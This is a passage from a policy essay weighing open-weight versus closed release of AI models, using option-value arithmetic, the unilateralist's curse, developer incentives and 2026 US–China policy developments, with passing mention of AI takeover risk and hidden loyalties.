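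Suppose that publishing a model provides 10 more units of benefit than hosted access in each of two periods. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a one-time loss of 70 units.

Value of releasing now = 10 + 10 − (0.2 × 70) = 6

The developer could instead wait for one period, find out whether the model is dangerous, and publish it only if it is safe.

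Value of waiting = 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is the better choice because it gives up one period's benefit but avoids the loss. A developer that compared release only with permanent withholding, which is worth 0 here, would have released too early.

Waiting has this advantage only because the developer learns something. If it learned nothing, releasing in the second period would be worth 10 − 14 = −4, so it would never release and would end up with 0. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible act "quasi-option value", and here it is the full 8 units.

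Real tests miss things. If the developer's tests never fail a safe model but miss a share m of dangerous ones, then:

Value of waiting = 8 − 12m

The 12 is the 20 per cent chance of danger multiplied by the net loss of 60 from publishing a dangerous model for one period. If the tests miss half the dangerous models, waiting is worth only 2, which is less than releasing now. Waiting is better only if the tests catch more than five in six dangerous models. That standard is hard to meet if, as Krueger warned, current tests can't show that a system is safe.

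*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the argument for caution holds more widely than people had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. A hospital that badly needs a private model this year may be in that position.

### When waiting can't be undone either

In the example so far, the only loss from waiting is one period's benefits. But the OECD points out that both policies and benefits can have irreversible costs. Suppose that waiting also carries a 5 per cent chance that a small group gains lasting control, a loss of 100, and that release would prevent this.

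Value of waiting = 8 − (0.05 × 100) = 3

Releasing now is still worth 6, so it becomes the better choice. The two options are equally good when the chance of lasting control is 2 per cent. Someone who cites irreversibility only as a reason against release therefore ignores the chance of lasting control, which would also be irreversible.

The 5 per cent must include only the danger that release would remove, which may be much less than the whole danger. For example, publishing a model does little to stop a leader from replacing soldiers with obedient robots, so any risk from that source would remain. If release would remove only 1 of the 5 percentage points, releasing would be worth 6 − 4 = 2, and waiting would be better again.

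A single period of waiting may not add much risk either. Davidson roughly estimated a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup over thirty years. If the risk were spread evenly, and if every coup led to permanent rule and release prevented them all, waiting one year would add about 0.33 percentage points. That is well below the 2 points needed to justify releasing now in the example. But the result depends on how bad permanent rule would be. If the harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.2 points, and releasing now would be better.

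Delaying release by a few months probably matters much more once AI can automate its own research. Waiting therefore becomes riskier at about the time when models also become most dangerous to publish.

By waiting, developers also learn more about misuse than about power. A laboratory can test what information its model can provide about pathogens before releasing it. It has no comparable test for whether the release would spread power, and once a small group has visibly taken control, it may be too late to act on that evidence.

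### Learning by waiting and learning from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whatever people decided about development (Hanemann 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*). *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) makes the same assumption about AI.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, so they keep suffering damage. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

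Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. Let μ be the initial chance that the technology is disastrous, and λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would happen if the technology is disastrous.

Chance after t quiet years = μe^(−λt) ÷ (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ is 20 per cent and a disaster would take twenty years to arrive on average. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after twenty quiet years and 3 per cent after forty. A sector should adopt the technology when:

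Yearly gain > chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

The sectors where the technology would do the least harm adopt it first. The others follow slowly, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe.

The example assumes that half of the sectors couldn't switch back, and that a disaster would cause yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about forty years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost sixty years, even though it starts earlier. By the model's formula, the first sector would adopt the new technology after about nine years at 3.8 per cent, compared with about eighteen at 2.6 per cent.

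This happens because faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the large later benefits. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. The long delays also depend on assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters have little to gain.

Parts of this apply to publishing AI models. If more capable models do more damage, there is more reason to be careful about publishing them. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt a technology too quickly when other people bear some of the harm, and a developer that publishes a model likewise doesn't bear most of the harm from its misuse.

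But the model describes adoption, which can happen one sector at a time. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors use the technology freely while high-risk ones wait. A developer can do something similar with hosted access, but it can't publish weights for schools and keep them out of weapons laboratories. Release is also certain to be irreversible, whereas half the sectors in the example could switch back. In their model, the only harm from waiting is lost output. They mention that misuse depends on market structure but leave that for later work, so the model leaves out any lasting concentration of power caused by delay.

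Their assumption about learning is the most disputed. Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people may discover some harms only by using AI, in which case they learn nothing about those harms by waiting. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a danger equals the share of possible adoption that takes place in the first period.

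Suppose full adoption yields 10 units of benefit per period, and the technology has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it does 30 units of harm per period. The table applies Gans's model to these numbers without discounting later benefits.

| Adoption in the first period | Value if people can reverse it | Value if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 58% | 5.1 | 3.0 |
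| Full | 8 | 2 |

Waiting is the worst choice whether or not adoption is reversible. If it is reversible, people should adopt fully and stop if they find a problem. If it isn't, partial adoption is best, because it gives them a good chance of discovering the danger while limiting how much of it they are stuck with.

Hosted access is a reversible form of adoption, because a developer can learn from millions of users and still withdraw the model. Gans's argument therefore supports wide use more strongly than it supports publishing the weights. But developers learn little from hosted use about what people would do after removing a model's safeguards. Publishing a smaller or older model could provide some of that evidence at lower risk, much as partial adoption does in the table.

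Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They consider a regulator facing a firm that knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. If the firm has private reasons for concern, it may stay below the cap, and society then benefits from its caution.

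For open weights, this would mean a limit on how capable a published model can be, which the regulator would raise as evidence of safety accumulated. Koh and Sanguanmoo say the limit could also take account of time spent developing defences. But a limit only restrains companies that want to move too fast. It doesn't make a company publish a safe model it would rather keep private, so it addresses misuse better than it addresses concentration of power.

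### What the intermediate options preserve

Most proposals between open and closed release try to keep part of the decision reversible. They differ in what the developer can still take back and in who makes the next decision.

| Option | What remains reversible | Who makes the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Every stage before the weights are public | Usually the developer |
| Release behind the frontier | Access to the newest model | The developer |
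| Tiers based on tested capability | Access to models above the limit | Whoever sets the tests and limits |
| Vetted access | Hosted use, but not downloaded copies | Whoever does the vetting |
| Sharing among several institutions | Accounts, but not copies | The institutions, if they are truly independent |

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends staged release as one alternative to immediate publication. It argues that some future models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", but might become safe to publish as safeguards improve and society becomes more resilient. This argument from option value makes sense only if the developer would change later stages in response to what people learn from earlier ones.

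Staged release doesn't spread much power until the last stage. Before then, outsiders use the model on the developer's terms, and a plan to restrict access "initially" doesn't set a date for publication. A developer could keep finding reasons to wait, especially if it earns money from hosted access. One remedy would be a fixed publication date that only an independent evaluator could postpone, and only for stated reasons. The developer would have less control over the decision, but the evaluator would become a gatekeeper too.

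A company that publishes models behind the frontier can watch the closed version in use before it releases a comparable open one. Open models currently lag closed ones by roughly four months, which may not be long enough to learn much. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would take a year of hosted use, on average, to cause a visible problem. If problems arise at a constant rate, a dangerous model would have a 28 per cent chance of causing one within four months. Four months without a visible problem would therefore lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20 to 15 per cent.

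This policy spreads some power by strengthening customers' bargaining position, but it offers little protection if a few months' lead becomes decisive.

Tiered release depends on a model's risks rather than a fixed delay. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model only after showing that its risks are manageable, so most models could stay open while the most dangerous ones would not. This would require common standards, which don't exist. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 might carry high risks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the same risks, so R1 wasn't necessarily more dangerous, but no shared test existed to show whether it was.

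A good system of tiers could still leave power concentrated. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will become too capable for any open tier, leaving most of the world without access to them. They accept that this might be the safest outcome. But the closed tier would probably include the models most useful for hacking or designing weapons, which are also the most useful for seizing power. A few organisations would then keep the models that matter most to the balance of power.

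Raising the limits as defences improve would help, because a model too dangerous to publish one year might be safe to publish two years later. But by then the leading developers would have something better. Tiers can therefore spread the benefits of AI without ever giving outsiders capabilities equal to the leaders'.

For models above the limit, Özcan and colleagues suggest vetted access. Credentialed researchers could download the weights under security rules similar to those of biomedical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without ever receiving its weights.

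A developer can close a sandbox at any time, but once researchers have downloaded the weights, it can't be sure of recovering every copy, and a leak by one researcher can make the model public. Suppose each download carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a leak. With 10 approved researchers, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 per cent, but with 1,000 it is 63 per cent. A download programme large enough to involve a substantial part of the scientific community may therefore only delay public release.

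The sandbox is safer because the developer can take access away, but that also means it does little to disperse power. Researchers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to criticise it. Someone planning to misuse a model to take over a government would presumably close outsiders' accounts first. Any arrangement meant to limit the developer's power has to give somebody else access that the developer can't withdraw on its own.

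### Sharing access among several institutions

If making the most powerful AI public would be too dangerous, Forethought proposes sharing it with several independent institutions, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of different parties in the legislature. For capabilities such as political strategy, these institutions should have the same access as the company's executives and the head of state.

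How widely to share would depend on what the AI can do:

- AI that can give political advice or do general office work should be public wherever possible, because sharing it widely is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
- AI that can find and exploit software flaws should go first to people protecting critical systems, and to others later.
- AI that can do AI research should be available to the developer's employees and outside auditors, so that no small team can create hidden loyalties that others are unable to detect.
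- AI that can design weapons should not be widely available, but several government bodies should oversee its development and use.

This division is more useful than a single choice between open and closed, but a general-purpose model may have all four abilities. Its developer would then need safeguards that allow some uses and block others, and users can easily remove such safeguards if the weights are open. The most practical form of the proposal is therefore hosted access with different permissions for different groups.

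Forethought considers access by only one actor the worst arrangement. Even a capability that nobody is allowed to use can be dangerous, because anyone who got around the restrictions would be the only person with access to it.

Some illustrative numbers can give a rough idea of how many holders might be enough. Suppose a seizure of power succeeds only if every holder joins it, and each holder has an independent 20 per cent chance of joining and a 1 per cent chance of leaking the capability to dangerous people.

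| Number of holders | Chance that all join a seizure | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 9.6% |

If a seizure and a leak are equally harmful, expected harm is lowest with three holders. If a seizure is ten times as harmful as a leak, the best number rises only to five. A small group of independent institutions might therefore provide most of the protection against exclusive control that publication would offer, with far less risk of misuse.

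The result depends heavily on the holders' independence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one leader controls all of them, perhaps because he appoints their directors. Adding more holders of the same kind can't reduce the chance of a seizure below 5 per cent. Adding an institution in another country, or one that an opposition party controls, would help more than adding another agency under the same president. Foreign holders would also give people outside the leading country some say, although a government might see giving them its best AI as a security risk.

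The holders must also be able to act on what they learn. Forethought warns that sharing a model isn't enough if the computing power needed to get the best results from it remains concentrated. An auditor running ten copies can't do as much as an executive running a million. A legislature that discovers a plot also needs the authority to stop it and soldiers or machines that will obey its orders.

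It also matters whether the institutions have accounts with the developer or their own copies of the model. If the developer hosts the model, it can cut them all off at once. If three institutions each hold the weights and have enough computers to run them, no single one can shut out the others. But each copy is another target for thieves, so the leak risk would probably be higher than in the table. Where sharing a capability is too dangerous, Forethought recommends that the developer save records of its use and share them with several trusted outsiders. This makes abuse easier to notice but doesn't give the outsiders a comparable capability to oppose it with.

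Shared access disperses power, but only among the chosen institutions. Everyone else would have to trust that at least one of them stayed honest. That requires less trust than relying on a single company, but it leaves the public far less independent than a downloaded copy would.

### Should open models always stay behind?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to what it calls an emerging consensus that developers should publish older models and keep the best ones closed. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss two days before it released the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model. If this practice becomes permanent, businesses and public agencies that need the best AI will have to rent it from a few companies.

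The commentary gives some evidence that people use the freedom open weights offer. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. These figures show demand for adaptable models, but not that users needed frontier capabilities.

AI Frontiers also objects to how regulators treat uncertainty. It would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. It notes that society doesn't restrict groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm. But a shop can recall contaminated food and a power company can switch off a faulty line, whereas AI Frontiers concedes that developers may be unable to withdraw an open model if they discover dangerous capabilities after release. When an action can't be undone and more evidence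 is coming, weak evidence can be a reason to wait.

In 2025, the commentary concluded that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Project Glasswing's results less than a year later suggest that this is no longer safe to assume for hacking, because attackers could use a similar model to look for exploitable flaws.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the opposing case. It compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, and argues that all countries have an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. It proposes protecting the weights of the most advanced models, tracking the chips needed to run AI, and encouraging companies to detect misuse. On this view, a permanent gap between open and closed models is worth accepting because a single small group with an open model might cause a catastrophe.

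The nuclear comparison has limits. Governments can control uranium partly because it is hard to obtain and process, whereas a stolen model file can be copied indefinitely. Open models also come from several countries, so a restriction that only American companies follow may delay access by months. The strategy would work much better if the United States and China both followed it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about concentration of power, warning that a country with sole control of superintelligence could establish "an unshakable totalitarian regime". They propose that rival states deter this by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one country dominance. That might restrain a government's ambitions abroad, but it would do much less to protect its own citizens, because a rival power has little reason to attack a data centre to protect another country's elections.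 Keeping weights away from terrorists therefore leaves open the question of who will check the people who have them.

The two sides are closer on testing than their conclusions suggest. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that developers have models independently evaluated before release, send the results to government testing bodies, and document their reasons. A model that clearly gave terrorists a new weapon might pose an unacceptable risk even by AI Frontiers' standard. The harder case is a frontier model whose tests are inconclusive. AI Frontiers would normally allow the developer to publish it, while Hendrycks and colleagues would have more reason to keep it closed.

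Option value supports a limited delay in that case if further tests or improved defences could change the decision. It doesn't justify keeping a model closed forever, because waiting loses this advantage once it stops producing useful information. The choice then depends again on the expected value of release. In the two-period example, if nobody could learn any more about the model, it would be worth publishing at once with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, but not with a 40 per cent chance, since its release would then be worth 20 − 28 = −8.

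## Who decides when many developers can release

In the last example, a developer should publish a model with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, but not one with a 40 per cent chance. Two developers with similar models could easily disagree about which figure is right. The more optimistic one would then publish, and the other's caution would make no difference.

### The unilateralist's curse

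*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone. Such a group will act too often, because its most optimistic member decides. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

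Suppose several laboratories have comparable models, and releasing one would have a true value of −1. Each laboratory's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory releases its model if its estimate is positive, so it releases by mistake only when its error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time.

Chance that at least one of n laboratories releases = 1 − (1 − 0.159)^n

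A single laboratory mistakenly releases its model 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory does so is 58 per cent with five laboratories and 82 per cent with ten. Each laboratory is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but these errors don't cancel out, because one laboratory keeping its model private doesn't stop another from publishing.

In the model, the laboratories' errors are independent. But laboratories that rely on the same tests may make the same mistake. If half the variance in each laboratory's error is common to all five, the chance of a bad release is about 41 per cent. If they share the whole error, the chance is 16 per cent, the same as for a single laboratory. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make another laboratory's opinion less useful.

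Bostrom and colleagues also assume that one release is enough and that its value doesn't depend on who makes it. This is roughly true when several developers have interchangeable models. But Google can't publish Anthropic's weights, so a developer far ahead of its rivals decides alone until they catch up. Finally, they assume that every developer wants what is best for everyone, which is the least realistic of their assumptions for an industry.

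### How laboratories could correct for it

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors who can each act alone should become less willing to do so, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. Laboratories could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but this may not settle the disagreement, and some details of a dangerous model may be unsafe to share.

A laboratory can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. It should ask what the release would be worth if every other laboratory had considered it and decided against it, because its own choice matters only in that case. In practice, this means releasing only if the estimated value is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values of possible releases vary around zero as much as the errors in estimating them, the best threshold is 0.54 for two laboratories and 1 for four.

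With four laboratories, raising the threshold for release from an estimated value of 0 to 1 cuts the chance that any of them releases a model worth −1 from 50 to 9 per cent. It also raises the chance that nobody releases a model worth +1 from almost zero to 6 per cent, which seems a reasonable trade-off. But each laboratory has to know roughly how many others could release a similar model, and trust them to use the same threshold.

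Each laboratory could instead follow the group's decision, even if it disagrees. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines.

The table compares ways of deciding among five laboratories with independent errors.

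| Who decides | Chance that a release worth −1 happens | Chance that a release worth +1 doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| One laboratory for everyone | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 58% |

The last row shows the opposite problem from the curse. If every laboratory has to consent, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group blocks most good releases of this size. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

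A majority vote works best when many developers can each release a model, but who should vote is contentious. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to take an action favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed. A vote among AI laboratories would have the same problem. It would also correct the laboratories' random errors but not any bias from interests they share.

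### A gatekeeper nobody can correct

A sole gatekeeper makes far fewer bad releases than five laboratories acting independently, but nobody else can make up for its mistakes. Self-interest makes this problem worse. Suppose the gatekeeper earns money by withholding models, so it releases one only if it estimates the value at more than 1. It will then block half of all releases worth +1 and make only about 2 per cent of those worth −1. Outsiders could easily mistake this self-interest for caution.

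Governments can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide for nearly three weeks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as "a secret letter issued without warning". About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Anthropic disputed how serious the security flaw behind the order was, but its customers lost access whether or not it was right. Someone who had downloaded a model could have kept using it.

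People who act alone have also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the others who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so a rule of deferring to the group would have kept him silent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit history doesn't clearly support their principle. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset strong pressure to conform.

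Similarly, if the leading AI developers already have a financial reason not to publish, a little more willingness to act alone might bring the number of releases closer to the right level.

### Why a developer's interests differ from everyone else's

A developer that releases a model gets only a small part of the benefits and suffers only a small part of the harm. Let g be the developer's own gain from release, E the effect on everyone else, and s the share of E that the developer takes into account.

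Value to the developer = g + s × E

Value to society = g + E

The table uses illustrative numbers, with s at 1 per cent.

| Developer | Own gain (g) | Effect on others (E) | Value to the developer | Value to society | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | 3 | 50 | 3.5 | 53 | Releases |
| Chip seller | 3 | −50 | 2.5 | −47 | Releases |
| Seller of hosted access | −5 | 50 | −4.5 | 45 | Withholds |
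| Seller of hosted access | −5 | −50 | −5.5 | −55 | Withholds |

Neither company bases its decision on whether the release is good for society, so better safety tests alone would not change either decision. If legal liability made the chip seller bear 10 per cent of any harm, it would withhold the harmful model, because its share of the harm (5) would exceed its gain from release (3). Even with this liability, the other company would not publish the beneficial model unless somebody paid it more than 4.5.

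Real companies have all of these motives to some extent. Free models, like other free software, bring business to cloud companies and chip sellers. But the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation (training one model on another's outputs), according to the Manhattan Institute.

Publishing also helps Chinese developers catch up and win foreign users. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, publishing encourages innovation at home and lets developers distribute their models abroad without an export licence. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March, was partly funded by the Japanese government but turned out to be built on a DeepSeek model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, saying that China gives away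 the weights, sells related products and gains from other countries' dependence.

Companies change their policies as their positions change. Sophie points out in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that Meta, long a backer of open models, recently made its most capable one proprietary. Meta may have had a safety reason. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a judgement that Meta's new model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Meta still publishes other models, including Muse Glimmer.

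OpenAI has moved partly in the other direction. In March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, it announced plans for an open-weight model (discussed on a Lawfare podcast at the time), which became gpt-oss. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of strategic futures warned of "full AI communism", according to Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Shortly afterwards OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights, while keeping its own best models closed. These shifts make it unwise to count on any developer's current policy, though they don't prove that either company was insincere about safety.

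### The open letter and Anthropic's answer

The letter came during an argument about Chinese models. On 20 July 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering ways to discourage American companies from using them (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). Two days later, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies objected that losing access to these models would be a "tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors wouldn't face.

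Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. They argued that open weights create competition among chip makers, cloud providers and application developers as well as among model developers. Relying on a few closed models, they wrote, "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". They also said closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

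Their argument is convincing about dependence on suppliers but less so about seizures of power, because the letter doesn't discuss what happens if a few organisations own most of the computers. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", although they admit that developers lose control of published weights and so couldn't withdraw a model that had done harm.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. Signing required little of the companies, since the letter doesn't commit any of them to publish anything. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Google and OpenAI still depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic.

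In Anthropic's answer, published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He argued that whether a model is published is irrelevant to his main fear, which is that authoritarian governments will overtake the United States in AI. The worst model, he said, might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

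The two sides agreed on more than the publicity suggested. Neither wanted a ban, and Amodei accepted that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. They differed mainly over whether attackers or defenders gain more and when the government should step in. If a failed test could block a release, Amodei's proposal would protect the public from the most optimistic developer but also make the government a gatekeeper. His post doesn't discuss what a company like Anthropic might do with exclusive control of powerful AI, so it leaves the signatories' concern about a few providers largely unanswered.

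Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft rents out computers, and Mistral and Reflection develop open models. Anthropic sells hosted access, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley said open weights compete with its "corporate economic strategy". Anthropic also had a grievance against Moonshot, which had allegedly distilled Fable.

The Next Web noted that in June Anthropic had made an argument much like the letter's, when it protested that other models already offered the capability behind the government's order. Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, which is different from giving the weights away. The Next Web considers that position coherent but very convenient for the company.

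Anthropic conceded that open weights help competition, and companies that profit from open models conceded that nobody can recall a model once it is released. These concessions deserve extra weight because neither side had a financial reason to make them, though having a commercial interest doesn't make either side wrong.

### What Washington did

American policy had favoured publication before. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an earlier export rule covered the weights of some closed models but not published weights. The Commerce Department exempted these because it judged that the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

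The White House's voluntary testing framework grew out of an order that President Trump signed in June 2026. On 4 August officials explained it to AI companies in a private meeting, and reports of what they said differ:

- The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported an exemption for Chinese open-weight models.
- The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* described an exemption for open-weight models in general.
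- Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that it covered those from American companies.
- Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) also described an exemption for American models, but added that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

All four reports would be consistent with a general exemption. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders couldn't check.

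The exemption probably matters more for American models than for Chinese ones. The US government could not have forced Moonshot to submit Kimi K3 in advance, and it can download and test a Chinese model as soon as the weights are public. An American developer could submit a model before release, when a bad result might still change its plans, but the programme is voluntary, so the developer could also ignore the result. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law making tests permanent for the most advanced American models.

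Congress has been more interested in promoting American open models than in restricting publication. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which it advanced on 1 September, would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The bill does treat models differently by country of origin, but the announcements would not stop anyone from downloading the foreign models.

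The administration could go further by putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would in effect bar Americans from using their technology without a licence. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. By mid-October it had not done so, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

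A month later, officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to say on their websites if they use Chinese models, NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reported on 18 November. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials wanted to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing.

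On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees went further and recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They found that no American model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance, and wanted better American alternatives. Even these proposals would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models, and they would not affect what Chinese developers publish.

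### Whether a national ban could bind anyone abroad

A government can ban developers in its territory from publishing models, and it can punish local companies that use or host a banned model. Its rules can also affect foreign users of a hosted model, as the June order showed. But it can't delete copies of published weights in other countries. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model improved by an American startup, or to a modified version hosted in Europe.

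Bostrom and colleagues warn that if each country follows its own law, the curse reappears between countries, because the most optimistic government permits what the others forbid. Suppose three of the five laboratories in the earlier example are American and two are Chinese. If the United States bans its three from publishing, the chance that at least one laboratory makes the release worth −1 falls from 58 to 29 per cent. A national ban on publishing can therefore reduce the risk even though it doesn't bind laboratories abroad. But if the United States only bans its companies from using Chinese models, all five laboratories can still publish, and the chance remains 58 per cent.

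An American ban on publishing weights might also face a court challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. Controls on something other than publishing may be easier to enforce. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Amodei's proposal to restrict chips follows similar reasoning, since developers need chips to train a model before they can publish it.

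Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so Beijing has more direct control over their release than Washington does. President Xi Jinping praised the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI on 17 July, but China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models. In October Beijing announced draft export controls that might signal a move away from open weights, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary by the think tank CNAS. Such controls could reduce the risk of misuse, but they would also let Beijing decide which countries get Chinese companies' best models, after many have come to depend on them.

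On 23 July, the United States, China and nineteen other Asia-Pacific economies signed a statement supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments should coordinate their rules soon, because rules that each country makes alone will become harder to align. It also argues that open weights are unusually suitable for cooperation, since researchers anywhere can check whether a published model meets a standard without trusting the other government.

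That kind of checking is possible only after publication, when it is too late to withhold a model that fails. To prevent a dangerous release, the United States and China would have to test models beforehand and show each other enough of the results to be believed. Their companies would also have to accept that a foreign government might learn something about an unreleased model.

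## Reaching a verdict when the probabilities are disputed

Even if the American and Chinese governments shared every test result, they would still have to decide whether a model's benefits justify its dangers, which would require weighing very different effects against each other. People know least about the effect on concentration of power, which may matter most.

### One formula for the whole decision

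Let B be the ordinary benefit that a release adds, such as lower prices, privacy and easier research. Let F be the fall in the probability of a lasting concentration of power, and C the cost of such a concentration. Let M be the added harm from misuse that society can recover from, and R the added expected loss from catastrophes it can't recover from, such as human extinction. Then:

Net value of release = B + (F × C) − M − R

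Each quantity is measured relative to withholding, so withholding has a value of 0. F is negative if release makes a concentration of power more likely. R can also be negative, for instance if Greenblatt is right that open models lower the risk of AI takeover.

The formula has no term for the speed of AI progress because speed affects the other terms. Faster progress brings benefits sooner, gives defenders and safety researchers less time, and changes how much a developer can do with a short lead. An analyst who includes earlier cures in B and then adds a bonus for faster progress has counted the cures twice. A coup carried out with a downloaded model could also be counted twice, in both M and F. It belongs in F if the new rulers would keep power permanently.

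### How large the effect on power must be

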